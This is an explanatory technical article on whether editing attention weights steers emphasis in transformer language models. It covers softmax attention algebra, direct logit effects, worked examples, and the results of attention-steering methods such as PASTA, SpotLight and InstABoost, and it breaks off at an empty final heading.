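# Whether attention weights control semantic emphasis in transformer language models

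## Attention, word choice and the meanings of emphasis

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes a probability for each item that could come next, and a program selects one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To compute the probabilities, the model uses attention weights, which are shares between zero and one that set how much each position in the text draws from earlier positions. A large weight can look like emphasis, and some researchers change the weights while the model runs to try to change what it emphasises. Whether this can work depends on where the weights enter the calculation and on what emphasis means, since the word covers several quantities that can change separately.

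### One sentence through a transformer

A language model given the prompt "After the theft of her bicycle, the judge spoke about" might continue with "justice" or "bicycles". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. The larger has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers, and 36 layers.

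The starting vectors already carry a lot of meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token vectors of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller transformer, into 200 clusters by closeness. The words in 60 of the clusters were more abstract or more concrete, by human ratings, than would be likely by chance. So some of the difference between words like "justice" and "bicycle" is present before the model computes any attention.

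Each position in the text has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice, once from a set of attention heads working in parallel and once from a feed-forward network.

An attention head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

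$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together yield an attention score, which is their dot product divided by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This method comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, in which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. They divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would make the gradients almost zero during training. A language model also masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, so that no position can use text that comes after it.

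A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(s_{in})}$$

The attention weights for one position in one head sum to one, so raising the weight on one token takes weight from others. Suppose a head can draw from three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third positions lose more than half their weight, although their scores have not changed.

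The head now adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight, and passes the sum through an output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

This head output is added to the residual stream at position $i$. In the example, a head at "about" might give 0.6 of its attention to "judge". $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head takes from the vector at "judge", which might be that the word is a noun or that it relates to the law. After the first layers, that vector no longer represents "judge" alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, so a head in a late layer that attends to "judge" may be retrieving information about the theft.

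The feed-forward network comes next. It works on each position separately and so moves nothing between positions, but it is where most of the model's parameters are. In the larger gpt-oss model the feed-forward layers hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters, and the attention layers hold 0.96 billion. (The comparison flatters the feed-forward layers somewhat, because the model uses only about 5 billion parameters for any one token.)

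After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because the residual stream is additive, each logit can be written as a sum of terms for each head, each feed-forward layer and the token's own starting vector, if the rescaling steps between layers are treated as fixed. A change in an attention weight can affect the choice between "justice" and "bicycles" only through these sums.

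Current models depart from this scheme in ways that matter for changing attention weights. In the gpt-oss models, each head has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the head attend to no token at all, so its weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. The 64 query heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, so editing a key affects several heads at once. The layers alternate between full attention and attention over a window of 128 tokens.

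*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys linear attention layers, which fold all the preceding text into a running state of limited size, leaving no separate past token for a weight to single out. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi-K3 use full attention in only a minority of their layers and linear or windowed attention in the rest, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Tan and colleagues nevertheless compared 11 high-performing open-weight models in September 2026 and found that direct retrieval of individual tokens had a persistent role. The formulas above therefore describe only part of what such a model does, and in some models they apply to a small part of the layers.

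### Learned weights and attention weights

"Weight" has two meanings in this field, and the question in the title makes sense only if we keep them separate. Engineers call all the learned numbers in a network its weights. These include the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are set by training and then stay the same for every text. The model computes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ afresh for each prompt, and again for each token it writes, from the vectors in the residual stream. When Grindrod and Grindrod write that training generates the "self-attention weights" along with the token vectors, they mean the matrices.

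Changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alters how a head allocates attention in every text the model processes, usually in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas changing $a_{ij}$ affects one head at one pair of positions in one run. The subject here is the second kind of change, and "attention weight" always means the computed share.

### Three things called emphasis

In its loosest use, emphasis means a large attention weight, which is easy to measure but can be badly misleading. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that on a typical prompt Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, puts almost 80% of its attention on a start-of-text marker that has no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In one head of Google's Gemma 7B that they examined closely, the marker had the smallest value vector of all the tokens, so attending to it added very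 little to the residual stream. They think attending to the marker lets the head do nothing when its operation isn't needed.

Small value vectors at the first token seem to be common. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) covers five open-weight models, and in all of them the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than an ordinary one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that take in images as well as text. In those with full attention in every layer, sinks within the image took 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the head output. In the windowed layers of Gemma 4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the direction of the output a great deal. The attention weight alone does not show whether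 a sink's value vector is small or ordinary in size.

Input emphasis is how strongly a given part of the prompt influences the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a direct way to estimate it, which is to remove a token and see how far the probability of the next word $w$ moves:

$$P(w \mid \text{prompt}) - P(w \mid \text{prompt without the token})$$

Suppose that "justice" has a probability of 0.12 after the full prompt and 0.04 after the same prompt without "judge". The influence of "judge" on "justice" is then 0.08. Unlike an attention weight by itself, this difference measures influence, though imperfectly. Deleting a word can leave an odd sentence, and if two words in the prompt carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing.

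Output emphasis is how probable a class of words is in what the model writes. For a class $C$, such as abstract nouns, it is the sum of the probabilities of the members:

$$P(C) = \sum_{w \in C} P(w \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a change to the model raises the combined probability of "justice", "law", "trust" and the other abstract nouns after the example prompt from 0.35 to 0.50. The output emphasis on abstract nouns has then increased, regardless of which part of the prompt, if any, was responsible.

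Input emphasis (which part of a prompt counts) and output emphasis (what kind of word comes out) do not always change together, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. If an intervention doubled the influence of "bicycle" on the next word, the model might favour "bicycles", which is concrete. It might also favour "ownership", which is abstract, if the attention heads mostly carry over the information that somebody owned the bicycle. Evidence that attention weights control input emphasis therefore does not by itself show that they control output emphasis.

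Linguists use "emphasis" in another sense, to mean the stress a speaker puts on a word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured how much of this stress models can recover from text alone. They used recordings of English audiobooks in which software had graded each word's stress on three levels. The best text model got 68.8% of the words right. A baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent level got 62.0%, while the best model with access to the recording got 84.7%. Part of the text model's shortfall comes from differences between readers, since two people reading the same passage agreed on only 63.8% of the words.

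The paper's title refers to a further gap, between the model's internal vectors and its answers. A simple classifier trained on the internal vectors of Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7%, but the model reached only 62.0% when prompted for the answer with 500 examples, no better than the baseline. This is good evidence that a language model's vectors contain information about spoken stress that its answers only partly reveal. It has no bearing on whether attention weights control emphasis in the other senses, because the experiments did not change any attention weights and the stress being predicted is a human reader's.

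### What control requires

The claim that attention weights control emphasis is causal. If the weight on "judge" is high whenever the model writes "justice", the weight may produce the word, or something earlier in the computation may produce both. Four conditions help distinguish these explanations.

To test whether attention weights control emphasis, an experimenter has to change the weights at a layer while keeping the prompt, the learned matrices and that layer's values fixed. This is possible because the weights simply multiply the values when a head computes its output. Later layers will compute new queries, keys and values from the changed residual stream, but that is part of the effect. Elhage and colleagues use the same fact in a thought experiment, where a model is run once to record its attention weights and again with those weights frozen. Many informative experiments do not meet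 this condition. Deleting a word, for example, changes everything downstream of it at once. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by several measures of importance, including attention weight, and set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero to see how much the model's predictions worsened. That tests whether attention weights identify the tokens that matter, but not whether changing the weights is a good way to control emphasis.

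The effect should also grow with the size of the change. If raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.3 makes "judge" somewhat more influential, raising it to 0.4 should make the word more influential still, at least over some range. An effect that appears only at extreme settings may just mean that the model has broken down.

The effect should be specific. For input emphasis, the chosen token should gain influence while the model's behavior otherwise stays the same. For output emphasis, abstract nouns should become more probable as a class, rather than all nouns or all rare words.

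Finally, an experimenter needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, in the same number of heads and layers, aimed at randomly chosen tokens. Almost any disturbance to a network alters its output somewhat, so without this comparison, an experimenter who shifts attention towards "judge" and sees more legal vocabulary cannot know how much of the increase was due to "judge".

Researchers interpret this arithmetic and these experiments in roughly three ways. The first view is that attention weights set emphasis because, as Barbero and colleagues note, attention is the only mechanism by which a transformer mixes information between tokens. The second is that attention weights are a poor guide to influence because, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue, a token's contribution also depends on the size and direction of its value vector. The third is that word choice depends on what attention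 heads carry, because the attention weights determine only which tokens a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. This distinction goes back to Elhage and colleagues.

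## How a change in attention weight reaches the output words

A change in one attention weight can reach the next word by many routes, because the head's output becomes part of the input to every later layer. On the shortest route, the output bypasses those layers and stays in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. This direct effect has a simple formula, which shows what it depends on besides the weight.

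### The direct effect of one head

Take a head at the last position $i$ of the prompt, and let $u_w$ be the column of $W_U$ that belongs to the word $w$ (assuming that the word is a single token). The logit of $w$ is the dot product of the final residual stream vector and $u_w$. The head output is one of the terms in that vector, so the head's direct contribution to the logit is

$$L(w) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, c_j(w), \qquad c_j(w) = (v_j W_O) \cdot u_w$$

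$c_j(w)$ is the match between the transformed value of token $j$ and the word $w$. If what the head copies from "judge" points in roughly the same direction as the vector for "justice", the match is positive, and attending to "judge" raises the logit of "justice". With an attention weight of 0.6 and a match of 1.5, "judge" adds 0.9 to that logit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to find the heads in which one instruction in a prompt outweighs another.

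Elhage and colleagues distinguish how a head sets its attention weights, using $W_Q$ and $W_K$, from what it copies, using $W_V$ and $W_O$. They show that in a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, a token's effect on the logits through a head depends only on which token it is and how much weight it gets. If a head gives "judge" the same weight when computing the output at two positions, then through that head "judge" changes the logits at both positions by the same amount.

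Attention weights therefore give only coarse control over the output words. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep in" and "bay" more likely after "keep at", in both cases by attending to "keep". Because the head copies the same information from "keep" each time, it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep in" and "mind" more likely after "keep at". They often saw errors of this kind in small models. A larger weight on "keep" would strengthen both the right continuation and the wrong one.

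Tokens with equal attention weights can also contribute different amounts. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the transformed value $v_j W_O$ in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Within a head, the length typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. Direction matters as well as length, since a long vector that points away from $u_w$ does not raise the score of $w$.

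### Scores, weights and odds

Before the softmax divides by the total, each token has an unnormalised weight, $\exp(s_{ij})$. Multiplying it by a positive number $m$ is the same as adding $\log m$ to the score:

$$m \exp(s_{ij}) = \exp(s_{ij} + \log m)$$

Adding 0.69 to the score doubles the unnormalised weight, and adding 1.39 quadruples it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to write several published steering methods in a single form.

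If the token's weight was $a$ before the change, its new weight $a'$ satisfies

$$a' = \frac{ma}{ma + 1 - a}, \qquad \frac{a'}{1 - a'} = m \cdot \frac{a}{1 - a}$$

So the change multiplies the odds of attending to the token by $m$, whatever the other scores are. How much the weight changes depends on its starting value. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a weight from 0.01 to 0.04, from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 0.95 to 0.99. A boost of the same size in every head will mostly affect heads whose attention was already divided between the chosen token and others.

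The weights of the other tokens all shrink by the same proportion, so they keep their ratios to one another. By the same algebra, adding a positive number to all the scores in a group of tokens cannot reduce the group's total weight, as *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) proves.

*MORE* (2026) applies a version of this to an image generator, to keep multiple subjects in a picture separate. The method raises the scores between each subject's region and the text describing it, and lowers the scores between regions of different subjects. This multiplies the odds of attending to the right text by at least 7.4 at the first step of generation and by about 1.1 at step 27. No finite change of this kind removes a token entirely, because that would take a score of minus infinity. *MORE* also notes that the algebra describes attention within a layer,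 and that the effect on the picture has to be measured.

Combining the two formulas gives the change in a word's logit when the weight on token $j$ goes from $a$ to $a'$:

$$L'(w) - L(w) = (a' - a)\,\big(c_j(w) - R(w)\big)$$

Here $R(w)$ is the average match of the other tokens, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. More attention to a token raises a word's logit only if the token matches that word better than the other tokens do on average. If a head attends only to "judge" and "theft", whose matches with "justice" are 1 and 3, then moving attention from "theft" to "judge" lowers the logit of "justice", even though "judge" supports it.

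### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical attention head attends to two tokens, "justice" and "stone", and the possible next words are "freedom" and "rock". If the head attended only to "justice", it would add 2 to the logit of "freedom" and 0 to the logit of "rock", and attending only to "stone" would reverse these amounts. With equal weights, the head adds 1 to each logit, so the difference between them doesn't change.

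Now multiply the unnormalised weight of "justice" by 4. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the head adds 1.6 to "freedom" and 0.4 to "rock". The gap between the logits is 1.2. Since a softmax turns a gap of $g$ into odds of $e^g$, "freedom" is now about 3.3 times as probable as "rock". Larger multipliers give less and less:

| Multiplier | Weight on "justice" | Logit gap | Odds of "freedom" over "rock" |
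|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 7.1 |

The odds cannot exceed $e^2$, or about 7.4, because the head's attention weight on "justice" cannot exceed 1. In this prompt, input emphasis on "justice" and output emphasis on the abstract word rise together.

Suppose instead that the head can attend only to "stone", which adds (0, 2), and "brick", which adds (0, 1). If $a$ is the weight on "stone", the gap in favor of "rock" is $2a + (1 - a) = 1 + a$, which lies between 1 and 2. The odds of "rock" over "freedom" therefore stay between about 2.7 and 7.4. Raising the weight on "brick" from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the odds of "rock" from 4.5 to 3.3, but even an experimenter with full control over the weights could not make this head favor "freedom".

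These odds include only one head's contribution, and the rest of the model adds its own gap to the head's. If the rest of the model favored "rock" by 3 on the first prompt, then even complete attention to "justice" would leave "rock" ahead by 1, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

### What a head can reach with its values fixed

More generally, when the values are fixed, a head can only mix what the attended tokens supply. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) describes this limit geometrically. Because the weights are never negative and sum to one, the mixed value always lies within the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the line segment between them for two values and normally a triangle for three. The head's contribution to a word's logit therefore lies between the smallest and largest $c_j(w)$. Likewise, its contribution to the difference between two words' logits,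 or between the average logits of two classes of words, lies between the smallest and largest differences that the individual tokens supply. Reallocating a head's attention therefore can't make it favor abstract nouns over concrete ones if none of the attended tokens does so through that head.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision model, derives two further results that apply to softmax attention in general. First, as one token's score rises above the rest, the head's output approaches that token's value, and the remaining distance shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. This is why the odds in the table level off. Second, the outputs of heads in the same layer add, so their ranges add too. If one head can contribute a gap of between 1 and 2, and another a gap of between −3 and 1, together they can contribute anything from −2 to 3.

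A limit on one head may therefore be weak evidence about a whole layer. Heads may not even be the natural units for analyzing a layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the learned matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simpler components. In the attention layers, a component typically spanned several heads, so changing the attention weights in a single head could disturb only part of a computation.

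*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) also points out that a head cannot easily output nothing, because its weights sum to one. It can come close only by attending to tokens with very small values, as many attention sinks have, or to tokens whose values cancel. The gpt-oss models are an exception because of the extra term in their softmax. In such a model, the head in the second prompt could lower the odds of "rock" over "freedom" to even, but could not reverse them.

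### Beyond the direct effect

The direct formula treats the final normalisation as fixed, although this step rescales the residual stream vector according to the vector's size before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues show that the rest of the step can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, but the rescaling cannot, because it depends on the whole vector. If a larger head output made the vector 10% longer, the rescaling would shrink every component's contribution to every logit by about 9%. This would narrow the gaps between the words' logits without changing their order.

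The effect is harder to trace through feed-forward layers because they are nonlinear. When a head copies a little more from "stone", a previously inactive neuron may switch on and write something that none of the values contained, such as a push towards "permanence". The fixed values therefore limit what the head itself writes, but not the model's final answer. *Settling* (2026) makes the same qualification about the convex hull, noting that later nonlinear layers can turn a mixture of values into an output that is no longer a mixture.

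A change in an early layer also alters the queries, keys and values that later layers compute. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example in small models, an attention head that they call an induction head. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ms Okoro" and now reaches "Ms" again. The induction head attends to "Okoro" and raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next. It can do this only because a head in an earlier layer attended from "Okoro" to the token before it and wrote into the residual stream at "Okoro" that this token was "Ms". The induction head's key for "Okoro" then includes that information.

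The earlier head's output at "Okoro" has no direct effect on the next word, because the model computes the next word's logits from the last position only. But moving the earlier head's attention elsewhere could stop the induction head from attending to the name, so an attention weight with no direct effect may still be important.

Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the direct formula misses in practice. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B prompts with conflicting system and user instructions. Without intervention, the model followed the system instruction in 7% to 11% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. They used the formula to find heads that favored the user's instruction, and rescaled the values of both instructions in those heads. The rate rose to between 79% and 86%. Choosing heads with a gradient-based measure, which unlike the formula takes later layers into account,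 gave almost identical results. When they edited only heads the formula had not selected, the model followed the system instruction in 5% to 16% of cases.

The direct formula can therefore be a good way to find the heads that matter for input emphasis. In this comparison, the researchers did not test whether the formula predicts the size of an effect, and they changed values rather than attention weights.

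### Where an experimenter can intervene

An experimenter can step in at eight points between the query and the next word. The table follows the order of the calculation.

| Point | What an edit changes first | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | How one position divides its attention in one head | It can separate two tokens only if their keys differ |
| Key | How much later positions attend to one token | The effect varies with each position's query |
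| Score | The odds that one position attends to one token | The head still mixes the existing values |
| Weight | The share itself, and the size of the head output if the weights no longer sum to one | The head still copies only what the values contain |
| Value | What a head copies from one token | $W_O$ can write in only some directions |
| Head output | What one head adds at one position, in any direction | Attention within the same layer stays as it was |
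| Residual stream | The input to every later layer at one position | Many effects occur at once |
| Logits | The probabilities of the next word | The processing of the prompt stays as it was |

The algebra is simplest when the edit adds a fixed vector. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove that adding a vector $r$ to a query multiplies the ratio of two tokens' weights by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r \cdot (k_j - k_n)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

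where $k_j$ and $k_n$ are the keys of the two tokens. Only the difference between the keys matters. Adding the same vector to every key changes nothing, because it shifts all of a position's scores by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift. (In the gpt-oss models the extra term would not shift with the scores, so the edit would change the total attention to real tokens.) Adding the same vector to every value, by contrast, adds it to the weighted sum in full, and so can take the head outside its original range.

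Editing a single token's key changes attention, but some models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product. For these models, *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* favours changing the attention score instead, because adding a number after the dot product leaves the normalisation intact.

Scaling a token's value has a different effect from scaling its attention weight. In the first prompt of the worked example, with equal weights, multiplying the value of "justice" by 4 makes the head add (4, 1). The gap is 3, so the odds of "freedom" are about 20 to 1. Multiplying the unnormalised attention weight by 4 gave odds of only 3.3 to 1, and no multiplier could have given more than 7.4 to 1. Zeng and colleagues observe that a value edit leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged, whereas an attention edit reduces them. Rescaling the whole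 head output would not have raised the odds here, because at equal weights the head favors neither word.

Edits to the residual stream are the hardest to interpret. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Don't Lose Focus* that such an edit changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs at once, while a query edit adds a single term to a head's scores. If adding a vector to the residual stream makes a model write more abstract nouns, that result alone does not show whether attention weights contributed.

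Editing the logits directly can change what the output emphasizes without changing any attention weight used to compute the next word. For example, adding $\log 2$ to the logit of every abstract noun doubles the odds that the next word is one of them, by the same algebra that applies to attention scores. A combined probability of 0.35 would rise to 0.52.

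## The view that attention weights set emphasis

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method for strengthening a word through attention weights. The paper used Imagen, a model that generates a picture from a text prompt and in which each pixel divides its attention among the prompt's words. The method multiplies every pixel's weight on a chosen word by a number between −2 and 2 and leaves the other weights alone, so a user can make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. Scaling does not reliably help when the generator leaves out something in the prompt. Given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", for example, Stable Diffusion may draw only the bowl. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) points out that scaling strengthens a subject only where the picture already attends to it, so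 with a missing subject there is nothing to strengthen. In tests on 60 prompts with two subjects each, scaling often failed to restore the missing one. The paper's own method, which adjusts the unfinished image until at least one patch attends strongly to each subject, did better.

### The case for steering attention

People who build attention steering for language models start from a contrast with print, where a writer can put a phrase in bold. A model receives only a sequence of tokens, and its training largely determines how it divides its attention among them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* that users need an equivalent of bold type, especially in long prompts, where the model can miss a crucial detail. Similarly, in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) think models often ignore simple instructions partly because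 they give those instructions too little attention. If so, giving an instruction a larger share of attention should increase its influence, because its information can reach the position where the model is generating text only through attention.

Guardieiro and colleagues make this argument precise with an idealised transformer layer that applies simple rules. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the prompt, and attention sets how much each one contributes. Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply at some step, and steering adds $B$ to the attention score of each instruction rule. To override the instruction, the other rules must then be stronger than before by a factor of roughly

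$$\frac{m e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

With two instruction rules, six others and an $e^B$ of 5, the factor is 16/8 = 2, so the rest of the prompt has to be twice as strong to have the same effect.

The same theory predicts that if $B$ is too large, the model will stop using the rest of the prompt, including the user's question. In a test on a small transformer trained on logic problems, a larger $B$ meant that a conflicting piece of text had to be repeated more times before the model dropped a fact or a rule, while accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

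The theory assumes that a rule has its proper effect once the layer attends to it. In a real model, whether it does depends on the value vectors, so experiments are needed to determine how well the argument applies to real models.

### Steering selected heads

Zhang and colleagues call their method PASTA. The user marks part of the prompt, and in certain heads PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by a small number $\alpha$, normally 0.01. It then divides all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to one again:

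$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{\text{marked}} a_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{\text{unmarked}} a_{ij}$$

This multiplies the odds of attending to the marked text by 100 (the same as adding about 4.6 to its attention scores). An instruction that had 5% of a head's attention now has 84%.

To choose the heads, they steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads by their results on each task, and kept those near the top of every ranking. In LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, this left 25 to 86 of the 1,024 heads.

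They used four tasks. In three of them the model reads a short biography. It has to give the person's occupation in JSON (a data format), or rewrite the text with "they" in place of "she" and "he", or simply name the occupation, which the marked first sentence mentions. In the fourth task, CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, such as that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. The score is how often the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

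| Prompt or method | Valid JSON | Pronouns changed | Occupation correct | New fact preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 18.6 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other tasks | 88.2 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 |

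The fourth row matters most for practical use, since users rarely have 1,000 labelled examples of their task. PASTA beat every form of prompting even in that row.

However, better wording alone could have supplied just over half of PASTA's gain over the plain prompt. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the JSON and pronoun instructions, the average score of LLaMA-7B and an older model, GPT-J, rose from 47.9% to 67.1% without steering. Steering with PASTA brought the average to 83.5% with the original wording and 86.9% with the new wording.

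PASTA also shows that steering attention too strongly can make answers less accurate. With heads chosen on all four tasks, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but it gave the right occupation in only 18.6% of cases, down from 25.1%. The biography, which the model needed to identify the occupation, received less attention in the steered heads.

LLaMA-7B did worse at JSON with all its heads steered than with the plain prompt. As the number of steered heads grew, the model followed the instruction more often, but beyond some point its answers became less accurate and less fluent. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. They also warn against setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the unmarked text from the steered heads and degrades the output.

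### Steering every head

Searching for heads is slow, so Venkateswaran and Contractor designed SpotLight, which avoids the search by operating in every head of every layer. At each position, it adds up the attention weights on the marked tokens. If the total $\psi$ is below a target $\psi^*$, SpotLight adds $\log(\psi^*/\psi)$ to the score of each marked token and recomputes the softmax. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

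With the usual target of 0.1, a head that gives the instruction 2% of its attention has its unnormalised weights on the instruction multiplied by 5. The new share is 9.3%. (It falls slightly short of the target because the softmax total grows as well. The shortfall is never large, since the new share is always at least $\psi^*/(1+\psi^*)$, or 9.1%.)

SpotLight was tested on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven models. The share rose from 42% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% in Qwen2.5 72B. PASTA's effect on the same models ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3.

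On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two of ten paragraphs, SpotLight raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points. But the experimenters marked the supporting facts, which a user could do only after finding them. The result is good evidence that attention affects which facts a model uses, but weaker evidence that steering would help someone who doesn't yet know where the answer is.

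Venkateswaran and Contractor also compared steering with repeating the instructions. In conversations of five turns, the unsteered model's accuracy dropped by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when the user repeated them at every turn. SpotLight did better than repetition, and using both helped further, but repetition alone removed most of the decline and takes no work to implement.

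The finding that steering all heads works best seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found it harmful. The difference is probably due to steering strength, since PASTA can raise the emphasized text's share of attention from 5% to 84%, whereas SpotLight stops at about 10%. When Venkateswaran and Contractor steered only one layer or one head of Llama 3.1 8B, results varied widely and were often worse than with no steering.

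On IFEval, scores stayed about the same across a range of attention targets. If attention to an instruction sets its influence, higher targets should have had a larger effect. Either a small increase in attention already gives these instructions all the benefit they can get from it, or attention and influence are less closely related than the simplest version of the view suggests.

In the conference version of the paper, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) give an example in which the user asks Qwen2.5 7B which cryptocurrency is popular. The instructions include avoiding stock investments and using the word "blue". Without steering, the model recommends "blue chip" cryptocurrencies. With a target of 0.1, it writes a sentence about a blue sky over a lake, which satisfies every instruction but ignores the question. At an extreme target, it produces disconnected fragments.

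Guardieiro and colleagues propose a simpler rule, InstABoost, which adds the same number $B$ to the score of every instruction token in all heads. Because it has no target for attention, a head that gives the instruction almost no attention stays almost unchanged, while SpotLight would raise that head and all the others to about 9%. This may be why SpotLight more often loses information from the rest of the prompt.

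The comparison used Llama-3-8B. When the instruction was to express an emotion, such as sadness, a classifier found the emotion in 4% of answers without any instruction, 69% with the instruction alone, 88% with InstABoost and 93% with SpotLight. When the instruction set a persona for the model, the success rate was 86% with the instruction alone, 92.5% with InstABoost and 79% with SpotLight. On general question answering, InstABoost and the plain instruction tied at 62.5%, and on avoiding toxic text the plain instruction was slightly ahead (64% against 62%, well within the margin of error). InstABoost clearly helped with emotion, although the plain instruction accounted for most of the increase over no instruction. It probably helped a little with personas and had no measurable effect on the other two tasks.

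They tuned each method's strength on separate examples, where they could, and excluded settings at which the text became too disfluent. They also raised the strength to see how the output would fail. As SpotLight's target increased, the text stayed readable but stopped addressing the question. At a target of 0.4, the model was asked to define art while sounding sad and talked only about its sadness. InstABoost's answer was still on topic when the method multiplied the unnormalised weights by 19, but a language model acting as judge scored its fluency at 1 out of 2, down from 2.

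*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* describes a newer method for addressing this risk. The method scales the stored keys and values, compares the steered probabilities with the original ones at each step, and adjusts the steering strength based on that comparison.

Each of these papers reports that its own method outperforms earlier ones, and usually reports weaker results for the earlier methods than their inventors did. Some of this reflects real improvement, but some must come from the choice of tasks and how carefully the methods were tuned. The gains vary too much for an average to be informative. At the high end, Silva, Ayed and colleagues report in *Pay Attention to What Matters* that raising the attention scores of instruction tokens increased accuracy on certain instructions from 29.4% to 60.4%.

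### Editing keys instead of weights

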